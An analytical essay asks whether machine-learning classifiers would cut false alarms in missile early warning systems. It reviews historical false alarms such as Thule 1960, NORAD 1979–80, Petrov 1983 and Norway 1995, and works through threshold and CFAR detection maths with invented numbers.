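# Would machine learning reduce false alarms in missile early warning?

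## What a missile warning system does and what counts as a false alarm

A missile early warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that a government uses to detect missile launches and determine whether a missile is heading toward its territory. The United States built its first warning radars in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers, and later added satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine. Russia also uses both satellites and radars. When Hruby and Miller described the three countries' systems in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), China still relied only on ground-based sensors, though Russia had already announced that it was helping China build a more complete system.

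False alarms in such a system are dangerous because US policy since 1979 has kept the option of launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before its warheads land. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners allowed 30 minutes from warning to launch and that the launch sequence takes at least five, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, the call to the president and the president's decision. A president who used the option on a mistaken warning would start a nuclear war. Mistaken warnings do occur. In 1983, a Soviet duty officer's system reported American missiles that nobody had fired.

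Some analysts think machine learning would make such mistakes rarer. They mean a learned classifier, software that sorts events into classes using a rule that a computer has fitted to labelled examples, rather than one written by a programmer, as in older software. The idea has moved beyond academic discussion. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems are already semi-automated but still depend on people to interpret incoming data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. In 2024, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was already developing software for the US Space Force that aims to reduce false missile tracks.

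### From the sensor to the leader

When a rocket launches, infrared sensors on American satellites can detect the heat from its exhaust plume. The satellite data go to a control station at Buckley, in Colorado, where software combines successive detections into a track of a single moving object, with an estimated position and heading. If two satellites detect the plume from different angles, the software can locate it in three dimensions. An operator then has a short time to decide whether to release an event report to the command centres. In a fictional scene set at Buckley in 2028, Falcone and his co-authors give a sergeant less than two minutes to evaluate the warning and report it.

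After a few minutes the engine burns out and its bright plume disappears, so radar has to track the cold object as it coasts through space. The United States has large warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, which can measure the object's path and calculate where it will come down. Satellite and radar data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns both governments of attack. According to Hruby and Miller, analysts there check that the satellite detection is genuine, look for radar corroboration and validate the calculated trajectory and target. They alert military and political leaders quickly, but only if they believe the threat is real.

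The demand for corroboration is called dual phenomenology, which Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe as confirmation by two independent sensing methods. Two types of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, must both confirm an attack. Sunlight reflected off a high cloud can register as heat on an infrared detector, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Requiring both sensors delays confirmation because the radar can't detect the object until it comes into view. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight, come into view even later.

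The two sensor types also do not cover everything. US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for American nuclear forces, has graded each sensor system by how much of a defined threat area it covers. A system earns the top grade, green, at 75 percent, so it can leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered.

Each country chooses the order of these steps. In the United States, an analyst reviews a warning before it reaches the leadership. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership as soon as the system records a launch. The human operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the alert is an error and should go no further.

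### What the 2011 instruction lays down

Much of what the public knows about the American procedure comes from one document, Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16 of September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. Its director, Hayes, goes through the 111 pages in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026). He cautions that a newer instruction may have superseded the 2011 instruction and that new equipment may have replaced much of what it covers, but he thinks the basic design still holds.

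The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a real event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from background noise, including aurora, solar glare, interference and satellites already known to be in orbit. Discrimination, the next step, means deciding which of these events threaten the United States or its interests, based on characteristics such as location and direction of flight. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer link or by voice, with enough detail for someone to act on it.

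A false alarm can therefore begin in two ways. The system can fail at detection and mistake sunlight for a rocket, or it can detect a real rocket but fail at discrimination and mistake a peaceful launch for an attack. Real launches are common. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

For each role, Strategic Command acknowledged a relationship between how well the system performs it and how many anomalous reports come out. Operators can adjust that relationship, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." A fixed threshold illustrates why. The system reports a detection when some measured quantity, such as brightness, exceeds a set value. If engineers lower the threshold, the satellite detects fainter missiles but also more sun glint, which is sunlight reflected into the sensor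 from cloud, ice or water. If they raise it, the system stops reporting the glint but also misses some missiles. Because engineers can already reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, machine learning is only worth considering if it reduces them without missing more attacks.

### Strategic and theatre warning

How sensitive a warning system should be depends on who receives the warning. Strategic warning serves the president and others who would decide on nuclear retaliation, and Strategic Command required it to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous." Theatre warning serves commanders and troops in a region, who may have minutes or less before a short-range missile hits. They need to take cover or fire an interceptor, and taking cover unnecessarily does little harm.

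Theatre commanders therefore adopted a doctrine with the slightly misleading name of "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports." This makes a false-alarm figure from a theatre system a poor guide to a strategic one, even where they use the same hardware. They share much of it, since the infrared satellites and the Buckley control station feed both. Hayes worries that a fault in a shared sensor or ground station could affect regional and nuclear warning at the same time.

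He is also sceptical of the word "unambiguous", which recurs throughout the instruction. He argues that real information usually arrives degraded, and that designing procedures on the assumption that it won't is "likely often misleading if not delusional." That criticism of the vocabulary seems fair, but the word is still useful as a statement of priorities, because an engineer can infer from it which error the strategic customer most wants to avoid.

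### Three levels of false alarm

"False alarm" can refer to at least three things, and much of the argument about machine learning depends on keeping them apart.

The lowest level is the false track, a series of detections that software joins into a moving object resembling a missile when no missile is there. It may stay on an operator's screen for a few seconds. The next level is the false event report, which someone has released to users outside the sensor site. The theatre procedures in SI 534-16 define a false report as one that fails the release criteria or describes an event that never happened, and the crew responsible must cancel it at once. In peacetime those crews must take two separate actions to release any report, to prevent accidental releases, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis. The highest level is the false warning to leaders, when a command centre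 tells a president or prime minister that an attack is or may be under way when there is none.

Very few of the events that enter a missile warning system reach the highest stage of review. The clearest published evidence dates from around 1980 and covers the conferences that American officers called to discuss launches. Hayes reproduces a table from a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis in which routine conferences more than doubled from their late-1970s level and conferences to evaluate a possible threat rose fourfold. Only six events reached a threat assessment conference. The counts include real but harmless launches as well as errors, so they are not a count of false alarms, but they show how steeply the numbers fall from one stage to the next. No comparable figures for today's system are public.

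Because the numbers fall so steeply from one level to the next, a result at one level is hard to apply to another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software produces 1,000 false tracks in a year, operators release 10 of them as event reports, and one of those reaches the leaders. A new classifier then removes 800 of the tracks. If it removes easy and hard cases in equal proportion, false event reports should drop from 10 to two. But the 800 may all be tracks that operators already dismissed at a glance. In that case, the 10 deceptive tracks remain, operators release them as before, and one still reaches the leaders despite the 80 percent cut in false tracks.

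False event reports could also rise by half even as false tracks fell by four-fifths. Operators might come to trust the cleaner screen and release 15 of the remaining 200 tracks. With fewer distractions, they might instead examine each track more closely and release only five. Counting false tracks alone would not show which had happened.

Some false alarms do not start at the lowest level. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, and the result looked like a full attack. The satellites and radars had detected no such attack, so better filtering of sun glint would not have prevented the alarm. Discussing the incident in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) points out that a realistic training tape is designed to contain all the sensor data that a real attack would produce.

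### Counting the errors

At whichever level one counts, a yes-or-no warning has four possible outcomes.

| | The system reports an attack | The system reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is under way | Correct detection | Missed attack |
| No attack is under way | False alarm | Correct silence |

The detection rate, calculated from the upper row, is the share of real attacks that the system reports. A system that reports 98 of 100 attacks has a detection rate of 98 percent and misses two. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the lower row, is the share of harmless events that the system reports as attacks. Five false alarms from 10,000 harmless events give a rate of 0.05 percent.

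Each rate means little without the other, because a system that is switched off has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every launch. Strategic Command's theatre procedures call the failure to report an event that meets the release criteria a "mission failure". That sounds more serious than "false report", although a false report could do more harm if it were passed up the strategic chain.

Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are false, which is probably what a leader would most like to know. That share also depends on the base rate, or how often real attacks occur. In a year without an attack, all five alarms in the example are false, even though the system handled 99.95 percent of harmless events correctly. Published claims about warning software may use any of these measures, a percentage cut in false tracks, or a count of false alarms per day, so readers have to check which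 one a claim uses.

### The two positions

Hruby and Miller, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, make the most detailed case for machine learning in missile warning. They think a well-trained system could distinguish incoming missiles from other objects or noise better and faster than people can. It could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches from the same place, and combine satellite and radar data with other intelligence. It might also spot a failing sensor from the pattern of its errors. They acknowledge that most of these applications are hypotheses based on their knowledge of AI and nuclear systems.

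Depp and Scharre also think AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection, if militaries implement it properly. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) advised the US government and reported in 2021. In a footnote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it accepts that AI should assist with early warning and with combining sensors, to check what a single sensor has detected and "potentially eliminate false detections." The footnote is attached to a recommendation that only human beings should authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked with the commission, complains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people misstate this as a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command. He expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to warning.

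Cox and Williams (2021) also take this side in *The Unavoidable Technology*. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, count them among the scholars who think AI can have a stabilising effect, and give the example of more accurate and timely warning that gives leaders time to think. Accuracy and time are separate benefits, though writers on this side often mention them together. A faster system that is no more accurate would not reduce the number of false alarms.

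Skeptics such as Falcone and colleagues argue that missile launches of the relevant kinds are so infrequent that developers will have to train classifiers partly on simulations, which will be only as good as the intelligence about foreign missiles behind them. A system fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. They worry just as much about the operator. In their scenario, a sergeant used to check each warning against the raw sensor data, but he can't access that data after the upgrade. Because attacks almost never happen, the software will routinely be right when it reports none, and its operators will come to think it more accurate than it is. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Falcone and colleagues fear that several safeguards could fail together in the short time available to decide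 whether to launch under attack.

Lin adds that people generally cannot understand the inner workings of an advanced machine-learning system, so they cannot trace how it reached a verdict, as they can, at least in principle, with conventional code. He writes that an AI tasked with integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack, because the knowledge that exposed it lay outside that data. A leader at the end of a fully automated chain would have only that data to go on. Lin also grants that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, and he argues for choosing its applications carefully rather than banning it altogether.

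The other side makes concessions too. Hruby and Miller call sparse training data a significant risk and say that a person overseeing the system may struggle to notice its errors in the time available. Depp and Scharre devote much of their article to automation bias. Hardly anyone in this debate claims that a learned classifier would be useless, or that it would be safe without human oversight. The disagreement is about which errors would remain. Supporters expect fewer errors from familiar causes such as glint, clutter and broken sensors. Sceptics expect the remaining errors to include some that look convincing at every stage, and both sides could be right about the same system.

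## Sorting past false alarms by cause

A learned classifier sorts sensor detections, so it can prevent a false alarm only where software or a person would otherwise misclassify a detection. If a fault later in the warning chain generates reports of missiles that no sensor detected, even a perfect classifier of sensor data cannot prevent the false alarm. The case for machine learning therefore depends first on what share of past serious false alarms were classification errors.

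### The American conference counts

In the 1970s and 1980s, four American command posts evaluated missile warnings: NORAD; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and an underground backup in Maryland. When warning data looked unusual, their duty officers held a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes three levels of call.

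The lowest level was the missile display conference, in which the duty officers went over the sensor data together. Most of these were routine and dealt with harmless launches or with odd readings after someone had repositioned a sensor. A smaller number concerned detections that might threaten North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, officers convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started the first steps to protect the forces. The highest level, the missile attack conference, would have included the president. Nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported, or by five years later, when Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, published NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983, which Hayes reproduces.

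| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Officers went on to a threat assessment about once for every 167 possible threats. Marsh attributes the steep rise in the third column to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference, so the rise does not mean that the system was making more mistakes.

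According to Hart and Goldwater, all 3,703 routine conferences (the lowest level) from January 1979 to June 1980 resulted either from something a sensor had detected or from a change to the sensors themselves. Computer and communications faults were far rarer. NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980, so its spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year.

Equipment faults made up a tiny fraction of the odd events but half of the serious alarms. The senators give the causes of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and two of the four came from NORAD's own computers and communications equipment. One likely reason for the difference is that duty officers dealt with strange sensor readings every day and had become good at dismissing them, whereas a computer fault could show a complete attack on their screens.

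The other two conferences did begin with sensors. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, mistook a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. Odom later called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The false alarm was a classification error. NORAD staff could partly guard against such errors by checking detections against a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects in space.

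The conference of March 1980 concerned real missiles. Soviet forces launched four from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in training. The launches were not unusual, but Odom (1980) reported the next day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected fan of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The system had detected the missile correctly, but its prediction of where the missile was going was uncertain.

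Marsh counts all six conferences as false alarms and writes that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of them. The second claim can't be right for the October and March conferences, because the radar itself produced the false report in October and there were launches to detect in March.

### The moon and the sun

The radar site at Thule, in Greenland, was the first of three that the United States built to watch for missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October 1960, less than a week after the site began operating, the moon rose in line with one of the radar beams, and the system classified the echoes as a possible missile threat.

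A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. By then the radar had sent out more pulses, so an old pulse's echo off the moon could look like a newer pulse's echo off a much closer object.

Accounts differ considerably on how far the alarm travelled. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular version, in which NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir of work at the Thule site, describes thousands of warnings reaching Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where staff shut the doors for several hours. But NORAD's headquarters inside that mountain did not yet exist. The official history, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues),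 is much less dramatic and probably more reliable. It reports that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The alarm therefore counts as a false event report that the command posts rejected.

A classifier might have stopped the false alarm from the moon earlier. McManus recalls that the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts (frequency changes that show how fast an object is moving) did not fit a missile, but that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer. Software that gave those features enough weight could have rejected the moon echoes. However, a classifier trained before that night would have had no examples of them.

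Conventional remedies were also available. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes how the Air Force, to save money, had left a planned tracking radar, meant partly to reduce false alarms, out of the site's first phase. After the alarm, engineers added a device that changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. By the time an echo came back from the moon, the receiver was on another frequency and did not pick it up. Operators switched the device on whenever they expected a moonrise.

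The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is the strongest case for a better classifier. Oko, the satellites that raised it, followed long elliptical orbits that carried them tens of thousands of kilometres above the northern hemisphere, where they moved slowly and could watch for hours. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that the plume of a rising missile would stand out against black space instead of the bright, cluttered surface. But sunlight striking high cloud at a low angle could continue in the same direction into the satellite's sensor. Just after the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds over a missile field and one of the satellites lined up.

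Shortly after midnight, computers at the Serpukhov-15 control centre near Moscow signalled a missile launch from the United States, and later four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarms false. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors so at once or held the warning back. Investigators later traced the false alarms to sunlight.

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had been trained to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system had been on combat duty only since 1982, and he did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radars had also detected nothing, although this was weak evidence in the first minutes, since a real missile would not yet have risen above their horizon.

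Very little of this reasoning concerned the infrared signal. Petrov considered how plausible such an attack was and how reliable the equipment had been, and a classifier given only the brightness and movement of the spots would have had no information about either. His first argument was also risky, because an officer who dismisses five missiles as too few would dismiss a real attack that began with five. Marsh makes the related point that in the American system a mass launch is comparatively easy to judge and a single missile on the screen is hard.

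Engineers knew the positions of the sun and the satellite at every moment, so they could have trained a classifier to recognise reflections when the two were aligned this way. The first Oko satellites flew in the 1970s, so some autumn observations would have been available for training, though perhaps few with this exact alignment. The Soviet engineers instead cross-checked with a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator and observes the same clouds from a different angle.

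### A real rocket over Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's north-west coast, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected the rocket, which had several stages and climbed steeply. Its early flight resembled that of a Trident missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single missile from there could open an attack with a nuclear explosion at high altitude, to blind the radars before the other missiles arrived.

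This alarm went further than any of the others here, reaching President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects a Russian president to the military command, for the first time. Accounts differ on how close he came to any decision. Within minutes, Russian officers could see from the radar track that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen.

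The radar correctly detected a large rocket, but the rocket was mistaken for a possible threat. A learned classifier might have helped a little by ruling out a Russian target somewhat sooner. It could hardly have recognised the rocket, which was bigger than those that scientists had previously launched from the site. Norway had announced the launch to Russia and other countries weeks earlier, and the alarm could have been prevented if someone had passed the notice on to the radar crew.

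### Alarms that began after the sensors

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false alarm of 9 November 1979 arose while NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, so the usual story of a training tape is not quite right. The simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display and also appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. After a four-month investigation, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported to the Air Force that the investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger 1980).

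NORAD sent up 10 fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House staff, later described a night-time call in which Odom reported 250 missiles, and then 2,200, to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A minute before Brzezinski planned to wake President Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive assigns the call to the November alarm, but the time of night and the repeated 2s in the figures would fit the June 1980 fault at least as well.

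NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought the November warning was very probably false almost from the start. They checked with the radar sites, which had detected no attack. They also told him that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer to run tests on but had not received the money.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. Each test message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in a multiplexer, which formatted NORAD's results as messages after the analysis was finished.

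At 2:26 in the morning, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC called NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and each post was seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew that nothing was happening. The conference still triggered the usual protective steps, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

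Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

### Could software learn to spot the faults?

Proponents can reply to these two cases that machine learning could be applied to more than the sensor data. Hruby and Miller's proposal for spotting failing sensors could extend to processors, communication lines and displays. Engineers would not need many examples of faults to build such a monitor, because they could train it on normal traffic, which NORAD had plenty of, and have it flag any departure.

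The chip supports this argument better because it had malfunctioned before. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that the same component had caused a false warning on 28 May, six days before the first serious one. The May warning lasted six seconds, and staff recognised it as an anomaly and took no action. A monitor that logged the event and alerted an engineer might have led to the chip being replaced before the serious warning. On the night of that warning, software could have detected in the first seconds that the command posts were receiving different numbers.

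But the normal message contained only zeros, so a warning of a real attack would have been just as abnormal as the fault. A monitor trained only on normal traffic could not tell them apart, and if it held back suspicious messages, it might hold back a real warning. To distinguish them, it would have to compare the outgoing message with the sensor data. On 3 June the sensor data showed no missiles and the message showed two; in a real attack by two missiles, both would show two. A programmer can write that comparison as a one-line rule, so it doesn't need machine learning.

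NORAD's engineers took roughly this route. They added a program that traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input. They also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from a message's contents and the receiver calculates it again. If a 2 has replaced a 0, the codes differ. The sender must calculate the code before the message enters the faulty device, because a code calculated afterwards would match the wrong number. NORAD also replaced the zeros with a plain report on the state of the line, and gave its own staff their first display of what they were sending to the other posts. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, an assessment by Congress's auditors, concluded that such changes should prevent a repetition.

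One of the repairs after 3 June was a modification that programmers installed to recognise the same error if it came back. The department reported that the modification did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June. The programmers had built it from essentially one example. Machine learning software would have had the same single example, and although it might have generalised better, nobody could have known that in advance. Brown also told Carter that the suspect chip did not fail again in later tests, so those tests gave engineers no further examples.

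The November alarm is a harder case for the proponents. Lin's objection applies here because software that judged the simulated data by their appearance would have found nothing wrong. Only their origin was abnormal. A monitor would have had to detect that the data on the screen had not come from the radar and satellite sites, which is again a comparison that programmers can specify by hand. The investigators never found out how the data had entered the live system, so it is also unclear what earlier sign a monitor should have looked for. Keeping test software off the operational computers altogether was a more certain remedy. NORAD got its separate test facility in September 1980, after the alarms had shown the need for one.

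Learned monitoring would probably help more with faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for, such as a sensor that drifts slowly out of adjustment. It might also shorten the search for the cause of a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater saw an air of confusion at the command posts even after the officers had decided that the June data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack at that moment. A monitor that quickly located the fault would have helped. But the monitor would also make errors, and if it wrongly reported a fault during a real attack, the attack could be missed.

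The two sensor alarms from the conference records and the five better-known cases make seven in total. In three of them, a sensor system mistook something harmless for a missile, which is the error a classifier is designed to correct. Two involved real rockets whose course or purpose was uncertain, and a classifier might have helped somewhat. It would have made no difference in the other two. Seven alarms that happened to become public, five of them American, cannot give a reliable percentage, and today's equipment fails in different ways. Still, these cases make it doubtful that better classification alone would remove most of the serious false alarms.

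| Case | Cause | Could a classifier of sensor data have helped? | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the rising moon | Probably, though it would have had no earlier moon echoes to learn from | The missing tracking radar; a filter for moon echoes |
| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | A falling rocket body that a radar took for a missile | Probably | A quicker check against the catalogue of objects in space |
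| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack data on the live display | No | A separate computer for tests |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Real training launches, one with an uncertain path | Perhaps, with a better estimate of the path | More tracking time |
| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip that altered outgoing messages | No | Comparing messages with sensor data; an error-checking code |
| Oko, September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from high cloud | Yes, the clearest case | A second satellite with a different viewing angle |
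| Norway, January 1995 | A real research rocket that resembled a submarine missile | Slightly, by ruling out a Russian target sooner | Passing Norway's notice to the radar crew |

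## Comparing a fixed threshold with a learned classifier

Missile warning software applies a rule to sensor measurements to decide whether they indicate a missile. A false alarm occurs when sunlight or a falling rocket body satisfies that rule. The simplest rule compares one measurement with a fixed threshold, while a learned classifier can weigh many measurements together. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much that could help and where the improvement would come from.

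### One measurement, one threshold

Suppose a satellite measures the brightness of each spot in its view, on a scale where background readings average 0. These background readings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. Missile readings follow the same curve, but centred on 3. The two curves overlap because the brightest clouds outshine the faintest missiles.

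If the system reports everything above 2, it detects 84 percent of missiles but also reports 2.3 percent of background readings. These are false alarms on single readings, a step below a false track. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the false alarm rate to 0.13 percent, but the system then misses half the missiles. Lowering it to 1 raises detection to 98 percent, but the system then reports 16 percent of background readings. Engineers plot these pairs of rates as a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve.

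If brightness is the only information available, no software can do better than a fixed threshold, not even a neural network trained on a million readings. *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) sets out the classical result that a system has the highest possible detection rate for its false-alarm rate if it reports a missile whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen value. This ratio is the probability of getting a reading from a missile divided by the probability of getting it from the background. In the example the ratio is e^(3x − 4.5) for a reading of x, so a missile is about 4.5 times as likely as the background to produce a reading of 2. The ratio always rises with brightness, so a threshold on the ratio picks out the same readings as a threshold on brightness.

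### Letting the threshold follow the noise

Real backgrounds change from place to place and hour to hour. If the background in the example became twice as variable, a threshold of 2 would let through 16 percent of it instead of 2.3 percent. Engineers therefore often adjust the threshold to the local noise, a method called constant-false-alarm-rate detection, or CFAR.

Bauw (2026), in *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles with a partially complex-valued neural network*, describes the common version for radar. The software divides the returning signal into cells by distance. To test one cell, it averages the power in the cells on either side, skipping the closest ones, and multiplies the average by a factor

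α = R(P^(−1/R) − 1),

where R is the number of neighbouring cells and P is the false-alarm probability that the engineers want. With 20 neighbours and a target of one false alarm in 1,000 tests, α comes to about 8.25, so the cell must be more than eight times as strong as its neighbours' average. If the noise doubles everywhere, the average doubles and so does the threshold, and the false-alarm rate stays where it was.

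This works as long as the neighbours contain only noise. Suppose that 19 of them have a power of 1 and the twentieth holds a second target with a power of 40. The average rises to 2.95 and the threshold to about 24, so the software misses a target with a power of 15 that it would otherwise report easily. Objects that fly close together, as a warhead and its spent booster may, can hide one another in this way.

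CFAR also depends on the noise having roughly the expected statistical distribution. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (2022) compared two CFAR detectors with a neural network on simulated clutter that was sometimes smooth and sometimes spiky. As the spikiness changed, the CFAR detectors' false-alarm rates drifted from the intended value. The network's rate drifted much less, although its design did not guarantee this.

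Diskin and his co-authors think it matters that learned detectors generally lack a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR). By their definition, a CFAR detector has the same false-alarm rate whatever the unknown properties of the background, and most classical detectors meet this at least approximately. Their own network, CFARnet, comes closer than other learned detectors because its training penalises it for behaving differently on different backgrounds. A learned classifier could have a lower false-alarm rate than a CFAR detector over a whole year and still do much worse on one morning with an unusual background, which is the main concern in missile warning.

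Warning software also links readings from successive images into tracks. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite System* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this. The simple and common way is to apply a threshold to each image and then link the spots that pass. The other is to follow faint candidates through several images before deciding which to keep. The second method gives fewer false alarms and more detections, but it needs so much computing that it is hard to run in real time. Both methods are good at removing random noise, because noise seldom produces three spots in a line. They are less effective against a burning forest, which appears in every image.

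### What happened when NORAD moved its speed filters

In 2023 NORAD changed a threshold in an operational warning network of radars that watch for aircraft, and some of the consequences became public. According to the Heritage Foundation (2024), these radars can detect targets moving at 25 to 3,000 knots, and operators can set a minimum speed, or velocity gate, that removes cars, birds and weather from their screens. FlightGlobal adds that NORAD also filters by size and altitude. A balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a gate that removes birds can also remove balloons.

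On 28 January 2023 a large Chinese surveillance balloon came within range of NORAD's radars in Alaska. NORAD detected it, but other agencies had warned NORAD the day before and said where to look. After American aircraft shot the balloon down on 4 February, NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, admitted that at least four earlier ones had crossed the United States undetected, The Hill reports in *How China's spy balloon spurred a rapid shift in US sky patrol*. The radars had missed them on their old settings, and NORAD learned of them only later.

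NORAD then set its radar filters to let through slower and smaller objects. Within days fighters had shot down three more, for a total of four in eight days. VanHerck believed that NORAD had never before used force against an object in American airspace, and he judged that none of the three was a military threat, according to a Department of Defense press briefing transcript, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). Task & Purpose reported that one of them may have been an Illinois hobby club's balloon.

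The radars detected real objects, but it was hard to tell threats from harmless objects. The new filters do not fully explain the rise in detections. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defence who spoke alongside VanHerck, said only that the radar changes might partly explain it, and VanHerck said crews were also watching more closely. The response to unknown objects had changed too. In earlier years NORAD had sent fighters after tracks that the pilots could not find, and had attributed some of them to birds or weather.

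A velocity gate uses only speed, so no setting can separate a balloon from a flock of geese moving at the same speed. A learned classifier could also use altitude, steadiness and time in view. But if NORAD had trained one on tracks that had passed the old gate, the training data would have contained no slow objects, and the classifier would have learned nothing about balloons. Dalton expected the recovered objects to help analysts review earlier incidents. Such a review could supply the missing examples, but only once somebody knew the data lacked them.

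### Adding a second feature

In the satellite example, a second feature, such as how steadily the spot moves, might separate missiles from background just as well as brightness does (averages of 3 for missiles and 0 for background, standard deviation 1), with random errors independent of those in brightness. Software that adds the two readings and reports any sum above about 4.6 would still detect 84 percent of missiles, but it would produce only about six false alarms per 10,000 background events, compared with 228 using brightness alone.

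The same gain could be used to detect more missiles instead. At the original false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent, the sum rule detects almost 99 percent of missiles. In practice the engineers would probably use part of the gain to reduce false alarms and part to reduce missed missiles.

None of this needs machine learning. A programmer can write "add the two readings and compare the sum with 4.6" in one line, and for these bell curves it is the best possible rule. The improvement comes from the second feature. A learned classifier that uses both features will look nearly 40 times better than an old threshold on brightness alone, even though the one-line rule would do just as well.

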